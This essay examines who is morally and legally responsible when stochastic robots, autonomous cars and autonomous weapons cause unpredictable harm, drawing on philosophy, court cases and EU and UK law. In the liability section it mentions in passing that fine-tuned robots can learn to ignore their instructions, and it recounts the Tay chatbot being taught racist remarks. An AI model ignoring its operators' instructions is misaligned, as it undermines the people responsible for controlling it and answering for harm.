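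Their own solution is that robots have no right to act freely, because they can't respect people's rights or answer for violating them. A user who uses a robot to pursue their own goals lends it their right to act, and so is responsible for what it does. This answer is clear, but it depends on who counts as the user. The warehouse arm is used for the company's goals, so on this reasoning the company should answer for it, not the worker beside the bin.

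### Assigning responsibility by policy

Marino and Tamburrini accept that learning robots are hard to predict. They discuss a theory called *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning, which can sometimes guarantee that a program will, with high probability, learn a rule with a small error. For many real tasks, engineers can't apply it. Even where they can, the guarantee doesn't limit how much harm a rare error does, so a robot could satisfy it and still do something disastrous.

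They deny that this leaves a gap, because societies already assign responsibility to people who lacked control. Parents can be responsible for damage their children do, pet owners for damage by their animals, and employers for damage by their workers. Producers can be responsible because they profit, under the old principle that whoever takes the benefits should also bear the burdens. Society can decide in the same way which harms from robots it will tolerate and how to distribute compensation.

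This is good policy, but it doesn't settle whether anyone is morally responsible. Marino and Tamburrini say that any gap would concern only moral responsibility, yet they fill it with something closer to liability. If Matthias is right that nobody deserves blame, requiring the owner to pay doesn't change that. Nyholm notes John Danaher's worry about a *retribution gap*, in which people strongly want to punish someone for a harm done by a robot but no one is a suitable target. Compulsory insurance probably wouldn't satisfy them, though their wish to punish someone isn't evidence that anyone deserves punishment.

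### Two careful operators and one unlucky draw

Suppose two operators install identical robot arms. They run the same tests, supervise equally well and know that the risk is low enough to be acceptable. Both arms draw random noise before each movement. One arm draws a value that sends its gripper into a colleague's hand, while the other works for years without hurting anyone. Is the operator whose arm hit the colleague more to blame?

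Philosophers call this a problem of *moral luck*, the idea that factors outside our control can affect how much praise or blame we deserve. *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles* (Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin, 2014) discusses it using examples from Thomas Nagel. In one, a careful driver kills a child who runs out from behind parked cars. The driver will feel terrible but, according to Nagel, has no reason for self-reproach. If the driver was going too fast and could have stopped at a proper speed, Nagel thinks the driver is greatly to blame, whereas an equally careless driver who met no child is only slightly to blame. In these examples, luck affects how much blame a driver deserves only if the driver has already done something wrong.

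Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin reply that there is no clear line between faultless and faulty driving. Even careful drivers put others at risk, often on trips they didn't need to make, so perhaps every driver is slightly at fault. If luck matters enormously as soon as there is any fault, every driver who kills someone is a serious wrongdoer, which even Nagel would not accept. They conclude that the idea of moral luck is mistaken. A defender of Nagel could say that luck magnifies whatever fault there is. A tiny fault would then become a slightly larger one, and only serious carelessness would lead to serious blame.

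On either view, our two operators deserve about the same blame, because both took proper care. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin reach a similar conclusion about people who use driverless cars. They argue that all users take a similar risk, so all of them should share the cost of accidents, for example through a tax or compulsory insurance, instead of leaving it to the unlucky few.

The operators may still have different duties. The first operator's robot arm has injured a colleague, so they should help the colleague, explain what happened and stop the arm until engineers have checked it. We would think badly of an operator who used the other warehouse as an excuse to walk away. But failing in these duties would be a new and avoidable wrong, not a result of the random draw.

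To separate randomness from ignorance, suppose we replace both arms with deterministic ones that cause the same injury at the same rate, but only when the camera image has a rare pattern of glare. One warehouse gets the glare and the other doesn't. The operators know as much as before and take the same precautions, so it's hard to see why an unnoticed pattern of glare should excuse them any less than a random draw would.

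Engineers may bear more responsibility for a deterministic fault than for a random one, particularly if it happens again. They could in principle have found the pattern that triggers the deterministic failure, while no inspection could have revealed in advance which random draw the arm would make. Porter and colleagues argue that as long as a system's behaviour is understandable in principle, the people whose job is to analyse it have a duty to understand it. Engineers can still be to blame for a random fault if they left its probability too high.

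### A known rate of harm and one nobody measured

Two robots might each hurt someone on 1% of runs, but only one robot's makers have measured the rate. If being unable to predict harm were an excuse, the other robot's makers would be better off for having done less work.

The first group can't plead ignorance. They chose to use a robot with that rate and have to defend the choice. They could defend light bruises from a robot carrying people out of a burning building, but not burns to customers from a robot trying to deliver soap faster. They could also have used what they knew to warn people, add a guard or restrict the robot to safer tasks.

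Members of the second group made the same choice without finding out what they were choosing. Porter and colleagues note that ignorance doesn't always excuse people, who can be blameworthy for not taking enough care to discover whether their actions will do harm. Miller makes the same point with the phrase "should have known". In this case, checking would have been easy, because engineers could test the robot with dummies. If a robot causes harm on 1% of runs, 300 test runs have about a 95% chance of including at least one harmful run.

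An owner isn't negligent for failing to measure a risk that no affordable test could have revealed. An injury that happens once in a million picks, for example, would probably not appear in any trial the owner could pay for. The owner is still responsible for how they acted under that uncertainty. They could introduce the arm slowly, keep people away from it at first and watch for near misses. If the worst possible outcome is a death, they may have a duty to delay using the arm.

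Sometimes there may be no stable rate to measure. *Non-Determinism and the Lawlessness of Machine Learning Code* (2022) distinguishes randomness that follows a probability distribution from other kinds of non-determinism in machine learning, which are hard to analyse statistically. An owner who measured 1% last year may know little about this year's risk if the software, the stock and the lighting have all changed. The owner can therefore use a measured rate as a defence only while someone keeps checking it.

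The remaining cases in Matthias's gap are harms that nobody could have foreseen with reasonable care, caused by robots that it was right to use. Such cases exist, and robots that fail only under unusual combinations of conditions will probably produce more of them. But we can explain why nobody is to blame in these cases, much as we can for the bridge and the flood.

### Control without predicting every act

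Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's 2018 theory of *meaningful human control* doesn't require anyone to predict every act either. Its two conditions are that the system tracks human reasons and that people can trace the system's actions to someone who understands it. In *Meaningful human control* (2021), Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues compare tracking to how a thermometer's mercury responds to temperature but not to humidity.

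Predictability is neither necessary nor sufficient for meeting the tracking condition. An arm that always fetches the requested box but varies its route can meet the condition, as long as it also keeps clear of people. Nobody can predict its path, but its behaviour changes when the operator's reasons change. An arm that learned to take the blue box whatever the operator says is completely predictable in that bin, but it does not track the operator's reasons.

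Tracing is more sensitive to randomness. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues say that nobody would properly understand a thermometer that changed its reading at random. That seems right if the reading could be anything. But if it is never more than one degree off, someone who knows this understands the thermometer well enough to decide whether to wear a coat, though not to run a delicate chemical process. The tracing condition requires someone to know how the robot's behaviour can vary and how much that matters, but not which variation will come next.

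Miller's view that control is a matter of degree is useful when an arm takes the red box on 2% of picks. The owner has less control over this arm than over a perfect one, and whether that is acceptable depends on what is at stake.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues propose that designers define the situations in which a system *ought* to operate, as well as those in which it can. They call this a *moral operational design domain*. The warehouse arm can lift drain cleaner, but the owner might decide that it shouldn't while one pick in 50 goes wrong. That decision would give people better control over the arm's behaviour, although individual picks would be no easier to predict.

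### Randomness as an excuse

Some people may use unpredictability to avoid blame they deserve. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) builds on Helen Nissenbaum's 1996 argument that computers make it easy for people to escape responsibility. Nissenbaum compared blaming the computer to blaming the bullet for a shooting. Once we have blamed the computer, we tend to stop looking for the people behind it.

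Machine learning gives developers new excuses for errors. Suppose a program detects tumours with 94% accuracy. If it misses a tumour and its overall error rate is still 6%, its developers can say that it is performing as expected. If its accuracy drops, they can call the problem a bug, as if bugs were outside their control. They can use one of these two replies to excuse any error. They can also blame chance in training, since the same program trained on the same data in a different order may perform differently.

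But people make decisions about each of these sources of chance. The makers of our arm chose a policy that starts from random noise, the number of training runs to compare, and the error rate at which they would stop improving the policy. The owner chose how many wrong boxes the scanner would let through. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* makes this point about guaranteed error margins, which result from human decisions even though developers may present them as a fixed property of the system.

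Chance may fully explain why one customer got the drain cleaner and another didn't, but the company still has to explain why it used an arm that makes this mistake on 2% of picks, and why it let the arm handle drain cleaner. To do so, it needs evidence that it measured the error rate, had good reasons to accept it and took reasonable steps to protect people. That evidence would be more convincing if the company had published it before anyone was hurt.

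### Blaming the person nearest the robot

The opposite injustice is to blame an operator who couldn't have prevented the harm. Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for an accident, but this protects the system and the companies behind it.

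Nyholm contrasts how two companies responded to crashes in 2016. After one of its self-driving test cars hit a bus in California, Google admitted "some responsibility". A few months later, a Tesla in Autopilot mode hit a truck that its sensors had not detected, killing the man in the car. Tesla said that the customer was "always in control and responsible", although it also promised to improve its sensors. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* cites Tesla's crashes as an example of scapegoating the user. A driver who ignores clear warnings can deserve some blame, but a company doesn't make drivers able to intervene by declaring that they are in control.

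Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin accept that drivers could have a duty to watch an automated car and step in, as long as this prevents accidents and drivers have a real chance of succeeding. German cars had about one accident with injuries per 1.46 million kilometres between 2005 and 2009. If an automated car had one every 2 million kilometres, someone who watched it for an hour a day at 50 km/h would wait about 110 years for an accident. Few people could stay alert for something so rare. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin argue that publicly blaming a person for a death they never had a real chance to prevent is a form of defamation, and that it is especially serious when the state does it.

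Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues suggest that a person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system. A worker who has 0.4 seconds to stop a robot arm's gripper shouldn't take the blame for being too slow. We should instead ask who decided that a human observer was an adequate safeguard. The worker is still responsible for things they could do, such as reporting that the arm had been dropping boxes all week.

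### Blaming the robot

Some philosophers would place part of the responsibility on the robot. Alaieri and Vellino, in *Ethical Decision Making in Robots*, argue that when a robot's behaviour is entirely predictable, its makers and users are responsible for what it does. But if it works out its own principles from experience, as children do, they think we should consider the robot responsible. Autonomy and unpredictability together thus shift responsibility towards the robot, though they also make it harder to trust.

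Alaieri and Vellino's own example counts against their argument. Tay was a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its users, who quickly taught it to produce racist remarks. Many people blamed Tay, but Alaieri and Vellino say it was blameless because it never intended to offend. If responsibility requires intention, being hard to predict doesn't make a robot responsible.

Deborah Johnson considers it dangerous to give robots full responsibility and would keep it with the people who make and use them. Arthur Kuflik regards robots as machines that run programs expressing human intentions. Patrick Hew expects robots to carry no responsibility in the foreseeable future, and Wendell Wallach would hold people and corporations responsible for all harm caused by technology. One reason for caution is that people might build more dangerous robots if they didn't have to answer for them. Miller adds that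 nobody can punish a robot, and that a robot differs from a corporation, which we can hold responsible because it consists partly of people.

If unpredictability transferred responsibility, a manufacturer could reduce its own share by adding random noise to a robot's movements. Alaieri and Vellino could fairly reply that noise doesn't count, because they put most weight on a robot's capacity to learn from its mistakes. But an arm whose policy stays fixed between updates lacks that capacity. After it sends out the drain cleaner, it is just as likely to do so again until an engineer changes something.

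People sometimes blame machines. Hellström's *On the Moral Responsibility of Military Robots* describes a 1995 study by Friedman and Millett in which participants considered two computer errors, one that gave patients too much radiation and one that rejected qualified job applicants, and 21% held the computer morally responsible. Kim and Hinds (2006) found that people blamed a delivery robot more for its errors when it decided for itself whether to continue than when it asked for confirmation first.

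These studies are old, and they show whom people blame rather than who deserves it. They are still useful as a warning, because a company might be able to shift blame to a robot by making it seem more independent. People can also blame operators too much, as when outside observers blamed a dairy worker whose calculated share of responsibility was zero.

By contrast, *Adaptable robots, ethics, and trust*, an interview study, found that participants generally agreed that only humans can be morally responsible, however complex the machine. They seemed to feel an even greater need for an accountable person when users didn't understand a system or know how it might behave. The difference may come from the questions the studies asked, since someone can be angry at a robot that has just failed and still expect a person to answer for it.

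## Who is legally liable when a robot does something unexpected?

A delivery robot on a nearly empty pavement swerves and knocks over a pedestrian, who breaks her wrist. The maker then sends the same model along the same route 500 times, and it never swerves. A delivery company runs the fleet, and one of its employees was supervising this robot and several others from a control room. The pedestrian wants someone to pay for her treatment and lost wages.

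The 500 clean runs are weak evidence that the robot is safe. By the rule of three, they are compatible with a swerve on up to 0.6% of runs. If the robot swerves once in 100,000 runs, the chance of another swerve in 500 attempts is only about 0.5%. A court will probably have to decide the case without anyone having reproduced the failure.

### Negligence and the kind of harm

To win a claim for *negligence* in English or American law, a pedestrian hurt by a robot must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, breached it by taking less care than a reasonable person would, and so caused a foreseeable kind of harm. The duty is easy to establish, since anyone who sends heavy machines along a pavement has to take reasonable care not to hurt the people on it.

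The injured pedestrian may be able to prove foreseeability even though nobody could have predicted this swerve, because courts usually ask whether someone could have foreseen the kind of harm, not the exact event. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen in Edinburgh left a manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A lamp fell in, and an explosion badly burned a boy. He won because burns from a paraffin lamp were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not. In *Doughty v Turner* (1964), a cover fell into a vat of molten liquid, and an unknown chemical reaction then threw the liquid over a worker. The worker lost because the court treated the eruption as a different kind of accident from an ordinary splash. The robot's collision is much closer to *Hughes*, since a machine moving among pedestrians may foreseeably run into one.

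Breach is harder to prove. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a cricket ball hit a woman in the street outside a ground. Balls had left the ground about six times in 30 years, so the club could foresee the risk, but the House of Lords held that it was small enough to ignore. The American judge Learned Hand expressed a similar idea as a formula. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if its cost, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

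B < P × L

Suppose the fleet makes a million trips a year and injures someone once every 100,000 trips, at an average cost of £20,000 per injury. The injuries would cost £200,000 a year, and a pressure-sensitive bumper that prevented 40% of them would save £80,000 a year. Leaving the bumper off would probably be negligent if it cost £30,000 a year, but probably not if it cost £1 million.

Even if the company should have fitted the bumper, the pedestrian has to show that it would probably have prevented her injury. On these figures the chance is only 40%, so she would lose, as would the nine other people injured that year. The company would pay for none of the ten injuries, although its carelessness would have caused about four of them. Courts have relaxed this rule in a few situations, such as cancer caused by asbestos. A detailed record of the collision would be more useful to her, because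 it might show whether the bumper would have stopped the robot in time.

Courts can sometimes infer negligence from the accident itself, if the defendant controlled the thing that caused it and such accidents don't normally happen without carelessness. An English court did this in 1863, after a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse onto a passer-by. Barrels rarely fall out of well-run warehouses, but a robot with a stochastic policy may swerve even if everyone has taken proper care. The inference of negligence will weaken as this becomes better known.

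The delivery company would also have to pay if its employee in the control room had been careless. But if the swerve took half a second, the employee couldn't have prevented it, and the robot itself can't be careless.

### Defects that nobody can reproduce

Under *product liability*, the maker has to pay if a defect in the robot caused the injury, no matter how careful the maker was.

American law distinguishes manufacturing defects, design defects and inadequate warnings. The robot probably has no manufacturing defect, because it drew random noise as its designers intended. The pedestrian would have to challenge the design instead. In many states, this means showing that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, such as a filter that limits sideways speed near people. She would need access to the maker's test data and experts to examine the robot's policy.

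She also has to connect the defect to the injury. The maker could suggest that a stone caught a wheel, that a passer-by kicked the robot or that someone interfered with its radio link. American courts may infer a defect without knowing exactly what failed if such accidents ordinarily result from defects and the evidence makes other causes unlikely. This *malfunction doctrine* suits a new robot that fails at a basic task, but it is less useful after three years of repairs by other companies.

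### The European Union's new rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, and the old rules still cover earlier products. It defines software as a product, so a pedestrian harmed by a robot could claim against the company that wrote its control software as well as the one that built the robot.

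The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) defines a product as defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. According to the directive's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that open it, a maker that designs a product able to develop "unexpected behaviour" should still be liable for any harm that results. Recitals guide judges and don't bind them as the articles do, but a maker could hardly escape liability just because nobody predicted the behaviour. Putting a warning on the robot wouldn't remove liability either, since listing every possible danger doesn't make a defective product safe.

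The directive sets no acceptable failure rate. Even if the robots injure half as many people as human couriers on bicycles, a court will have to decide whether one collision shows that a robot was less safe than the public could expect. The court may also find a product defective because it belongs to the same series as one already proven defective, which could help people injured by a fleet in which every robot runs the same control policy.

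The pedestrian still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but a court must presume some of this if she can establish certain facts:

| What the pedestrian establishes | What the court presumes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The maker has failed to disclose relevant evidence that it had to disclose | Defect | The maker withholds the robot's log |
| The robot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | Defect | The robot lacked a recorder that the law required |
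| An obvious malfunction caused the harm in ordinary use | Defect | The robot swerved on a clear pavement |
| The robot is defective, and the harm is typical of the defect | Causal link | A steering defect led to a collision |
| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both | Experts can't explain why the policy chose the movement |

The presumption about obvious malfunctions may be the most useful for an unrepeatable failure. One example in the recitals is a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. A robot swerving on a clear pavement seems similar, but in a crowd it may have swerved to avoid a child. If the court doesn't consider the malfunction obvious, the pedestrian can argue that proof is excessively difficult, without having to explain how the AI works. The maker can try to rebut any of these presumptions. Faegre Drinker, a law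 firm, reports that a business group has asked the European Commission for guidance on them because it fears that countries will apply them differently.

Makers can normally avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the product left their control. The directive removes this defence for defects caused by software, updates or a lack of necessary safety updates, if these are within the maker's control. Makers remain in control of a robot as long as they can supply updates. This matters because a new version of a policy can be worse than the old one at some tasks, as Yang and colleagues found. If an update or continued learning changes a robot substantially, the law treats it as a new product, and the usual ten-year limit on claims starts again.

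The delivery company could become liable as a manufacturer if it substantially modified the robot outside the original maker's control. Fine-tuning the robot's policy for a new job might count as a substantial modification. Robots can learn to ignore their instructions during fine-tuning, so this rule could make the company that introduced the fault liable for it.

A maker can still avoid liability by proving that the most advanced knowledge available anywhere could not have revealed the defect. This defence would probably fail if longer tests could have revealed the risk of swerving, even though no test could have predicted this particular swerve. The outcome is less clear for a fault that appears once in ten million trips, because engineers know how to look for it but may not be able to afford enough tests to find it.

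The directive also excludes companies' losses and damage to property used only for work. If the robot crushed the pedestrian's laptop, she could claim for it only if she sometimes used it outside work.

### Late laws and a missing one

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to turn the Product Liability Directive into national law, and until they do, people cannot rely on it fully in a dispute with a company. Less than four months before the deadline, the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve other countries had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no known public progress.

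Germany has since passed its law, which was published on 27 October. Austria had not put a government bill before parliament by 4 December, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). In a country that misses the deadline, the pedestrian generally can't enforce the directive itself against a private company, but courts must interpret existing national law in line with it where they can.

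National laws will also differ. Reed Smith notes that Finland will continue to exclude the defence based on undiscoverable defects, while Germany keeps it with an exception for genetic engineering. Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that may make it easier to show that proof is too difficult. A court may have to decide whether the directive allows that wording.

The directive doesn't make the delivery company liable just for using the robot. The pedestrian would have to rely on other national rules, which often require proof of fault. In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive to help with such claims. *EU AI Liability Directive*, by the law firm Wiggin, quotes the Commission's argument that fault-based rules were "not suited" to harm caused by AI, because victims had to prove that someone acted wrongly, which AI's complexity, autonomy and opacity could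 make difficult.

The proposal would have made such claims easier to prove by letting courts request evidence from AI providers and by presuming causation under certain conditions. The Commission officially withdrew it on 6 October 2025 because governments were unlikely to agree (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*). Someone injured by a robot may therefore find it easier to claim from its maker than from the company using it, even if that company was more at fault.

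### When a company counts as the driver

Driving law has traditionally assumed that every car has a driver whom the police can fine or prosecute. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 changes this for cars that the government authorises as self-driving. To qualify, a car must drive at least as safely as careful and competent human drivers. An *authorised self-driving entity*, usually the maker or software developer, answers to the regulator for how the car drives.

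While the car is driving itself, the person in the driving seat is the *user in charge* and has immunity from offences that arise from the way it drives. They still have other duties, such as having insurance and staying fit to take over. The car can issue a *transition demand* for them to take control within a set period, after which the immunity ends. The car must give them enough time and deal safely with a failure to respond.

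This avoids some of the unfairness of expecting someone to rescue a machine at a moment's notice. A driver who needs three seconds to react isn't to blame when a fault leaves them only one. The Act also makes it an offence for companies to withhold safety information from the regulator or provide false information, and senior managers can face prosecution. The government plans to start the full system in the second half of 2027.

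A separate law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, covers compensation. If an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. The victim doesn't have to prove carelessness or a defect. If our delivery robot were an authorised driverless van, this would be the pedestrian's easiest way to get compensation, but the Act covers road vehicles and probably doesn't apply to a small robot on a pavement.

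American states have their own rules. Texas treats the owner of the automated driving system as the operator under traffic law. In California, police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo taxi for an illegal U-turn in 2025 but couldn't issue a ticket because there was no human driver. Since July 2026, California police have been able to send the manufacturer a *notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance*. The notice gives the state's regulator a record of violations to use when it oversees the company, but it isn't an ordinary fine.

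### A prosecuted test driver

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It kept reclassifying her, from vehicle to bicycle to unknown object, and discarded her movement history each time, so it failed to predict that she would cross its path. Uber had also programmed the car to wait a second before emergency braking, to avoid reacting to false alarms, and had disabled the car's original automatic braking during self-driving tests.

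The car was travelling at about 19 metres per second and was more than 100 metres from Herzberg when it first detected her. With a response time of 1 second and braking of 7 m/s², it could have stopped in about 45 metres. Vasquez had been looking at her phone, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive driver could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. The NTSB also criticised Uber for assessing risk poorly, supervising its drivers weakly and failing to address automation complacency.

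Only Vasquez was prosecuted. In 2019, a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Uber had already settled with members of Herzberg's family in March 2018.

Vasquez was partly to blame because she had neglected the one task she was there to do, but Uber's own choices had made her attention the last safeguard. Criminal law focuses on individual fault, which is much easier to prove against someone recorded looking at a phone than against a group of engineers and managers who each contributed to a bad decision.

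### A car maker that had to pay

*Benavides v. Tesla* began with a similar lapse of attention. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, in Key Largo, Florida. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that he bent down to look for his dropped phone and went through an intersection at about 62 mph. The car hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring Dillon Angulo.

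McGee settled with the plaintiffs, and the case against Tesla went to trial. According to CBT News, a trade outlet for car dealers, Tesla argued that McGee alone was at fault and that the car wasn't defective. McGee had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the speed. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let people use Autopilot on unsuitable roads and had encouraged them to trust it too much.

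In August 2025, a jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash. Tesla's share of the compensation was $19.5 million for Benavides' estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed, and the case page *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), published by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby group, listed the appeal as pending in August 2026. In July, the Chamber filed a brief arguing that the verdict would force car makers to adopt non-standard features and that the punitive damages were excessive.

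The foreseeable problem was that drivers would stop paying attention to a system that usually worked, so the jury didn't need to find that Autopilot had done something nobody could predict. Similarly, the EU directive's recitals count misuse caused by a machine user's lack of concentration as part of reasonably foreseeable use.

The two legal systems would divide the compensation differently. If Tesla's $42.6 million share is 33% of the compensation, the full amount was about $129 million. Tesla owed only that share, but under the EU directive a driver's carelessness doesn't reduce what the maker of a defective car owes to other victims, so a European court could order the maker to pay the whole $129 million and leave it to recover part of that from the driver. The maker would still pay less than the $243 million in the Florida verdict, because the directive doesn't provide for punitive damages.

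### Recording enough to replay the swerve

A good record can make an unrepeatable accident much easier to investigate. *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka, 2017) proposed that robots carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. The recorder would continuously store a robot's sensor readings, actions and relevant internal decisions, so that investigators could find out why the robot behaved as it did.

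An ordinary car's event recorder stores data such as speed, braking and steering for a few seconds around a crash. That would show that our robot swerved, but not why its policy chose to. To recompute the movement, investigators would need:

- the exact camera images, other sensor readings and instruction that the policy received, with their timing
- the exact version of the policy and its settings
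- the random noise, or the seed and the generator's state at that moment
- the commands from the policy, any changes by a safety filter, and what the motors actually did

Storing the noise takes only about 10 megabytes an hour if the robot plans two chunks of movement a second, each with 50 steps and seven numbers per step. The uncompressed images from three small cameras, saved only when the policy uses them, take about 20 gigabytes an hour. A robot could keep only the last 30 seconds, about 170 megabytes, and save them permanently after a collision. Ordinary video compression would save space but change the pixels, which might change the action.

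Even without the noise, the images and the policy would be valuable evidence. Engineers could run the policy on the recorded images 10,000 times, with new noise each time. If it swerved 9,000 times, the scene itself had triggered the failure. If it swerved three times, the pedestrian was extremely unlucky, but she would have an estimate of the risk. The recorded noise would show whether the policy's output had caused the swerve that day or something else had pushed the robot off course. Running the previous version of the policy on the same images could show whether an update had introduced the fault.

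California requires autonomous vehicles to save sensor data from at least 30 seconds before a collision and keep it for three years. The EU's Machinery Regulation, due to apply from 20 January 2027, has a similar but narrower rule. Machines with self-evolving behaviour that operate autonomously must record data about the decisions of their software-based safety systems, and this data must be kept for a year. Makers must also ensure that such machines stay within their defined task and space, and that people can correct them at any time. A separate log of safety software versions must cover five years after each upload.

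These rules may not preserve the records the pedestrian needs. If a simple program handles the robot's safety functions, the maker might comply without recording the policy's images or noise. The regulation's stated purpose for these records is also to prove compliance to the authorities, so companies may dispute whether injured people can use them. The product liability directive gives her three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable. If she waits 18 months, the company may already have lawfully deleted the data.

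If the law required the robot to keep a log and it had no means of doing so, a European court should presume a defect. If no rule required a log, the lack of one helps the claimant less. The defendant may also keep control of the best evidence. In the Benavides case, Tesla said it couldn't find the car's data from the crash, but an expert working for the plaintiffs recovered it from the car's computer, the Washington Post reported in 2025.

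### What strict liability leaves open

Under *strict liability*, a defendant must pay for harm even without being at fault. The purest form would require the pedestrian to show only that the robot injured her, even if no one could have predicted the swerve. The British insurance rule for automated vehicles comes close to this. The EU directive is less strict, because she may still have to argue about how safe she could expect the robot to be and whether anyone could have discovered the defect.

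The case for strict liability is strongest for accidents that remain after everyone has taken reasonable care. Suppose the delivery company fits the bumper, which reduces injuries from ten a year to six. Under negligence, the six people still injured may receive nothing. Under strict liability, the company or its insurer pays them a total of £120,000 a year, or 12 pence for each of its million trips. The recitals of the European Union's directive describe liability without fault as the only adequate way to share the risks of modern technology fairly. To set a price, an insurer must be able to forecast the number of injuries, but it doesn't need to predict when a particular robot will swerve.

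Strict liability can give the more dangerous service a financial advantage if it applies only to robots. Suppose human couriers injure 15 people per million trips, but are careless in only five of those cases. At £20,000 per injury, their employers would pay for those five, or 10 pence a trip. Robots that injured 60% fewer people would injure six, and their operators would pay for all six, or 12 pence a trip. Applying strict liability to both services would remove this advantage, but it would greatly change the law on ordinary accidents.

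The other weakness is that a payment shows little about blame. A company that tested its robots thoroughly and one that never tested them could each owe the pedestrian the same amount for a broken wrist. If an insurer pays and the settlement is confidential, the public may never learn whether the company tested its robots. Punitive damages and criminal charges can distinguish between the two companies, but both require someone to investigate what people knew and decided. The Automated Vehicles Act provides for government inspectors to investigate incidents involving self-driving vehicles in order to find out what went wrong and reduce future risks, but the courts will still decide who was to blame.

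## How predictable must an autonomous weapon be?

The law of armed conflict requires a commander to decide whether an attack would be lawful before ordering it. A commander who can't anticipate a weapon's effects has no basis for that decision.

### What a commander has to know

Most of the relevant rules are in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. It forbids *indiscriminate attacks*, which include attacks with a weapon that nobody can direct at a specific military target, or whose effects nobody can limit as the law requires. Commanders must do everything feasible to check that a target is military, and they may not attack if they expect the harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the military advantage. Article 36 requires states to review each new weapon to determine whether its use would be illegal in some or all circumstances.

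The Protocol doesn't list predictability as a requirement. But in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of talks in Geneva, a speaker for Utrecht University argued that these duties presuppose predictability. Nobody can weigh civilian harm against military advantage without some ability to foresee the harm.

This doesn't mean foreseeing every detail. Artillery shells, for example, scatter at random. If half of a gun's shells land within 100 metres of the aiming point, and the scatter follows the usual bell-shaped pattern, about 94% land within 200 metres and 99.8% within 300. The commander can judge whether to fire at a target 150 metres from a school without being able to predict where the next shell will fall.

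The effects of an autonomous weapon depend heavily on what else is nearby. Suppose a commander sends drones to attack every vehicle they identify as a tank. They recognise 95% of tanks and mistake 2% of civilian lorries for tanks. In a valley with 20 tanks and 10 lorries, they will on average attack 19 tanks and 0.2 lorries, so about 1% of their targets will be civilian. If the valley has 1,000 lorries instead, they will on average attack 20 of them, and just over half of their targets will be civilian.

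The drones are equally accurate in both valleys, and the commander could not say in either one which lorry they would hit. The commander needs to know the error rate and have a good idea of the traffic. The law can excuse an honest mistake by someone who made proper checks, but it would hardly excuse sending these drones into the second valley, or into any valley without first finding out who was on the road.

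Software updates also complicate weapons reviews, because lawyers rely on test results that an update can make out of date. Similarly, extra training made one kitchen robot better at some tasks and worse at others. In September 2026, states discussed a draft paragraph that would have required a new review after changes to how a weapon identifies, selects or engages targets. Ukraine defended this as a safeguard. The United States said it could not accept the paragraph and Russia called it redundant, according to a United Nations transcript of the next day's session.

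### Four adjectives in Geneva

These talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and incendiary bombs. Its parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal. In 2023 they asked the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) to formulate elements of an agreement without deciding whether it would be binding, as Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) explains. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, worked from a draft that he revised during the talks. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention.

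An earlier version called on states to ensure that the effects of these weapons were "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to the people responsible for using them, but that wording was gone by December 2025. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that In den Bosch presented his changes to observers in an online consultation in January. Human Rights Watch, a campaign group, asked him to restore the wording, arguing that human control over the use of force isn't meaningful without those characteristics.

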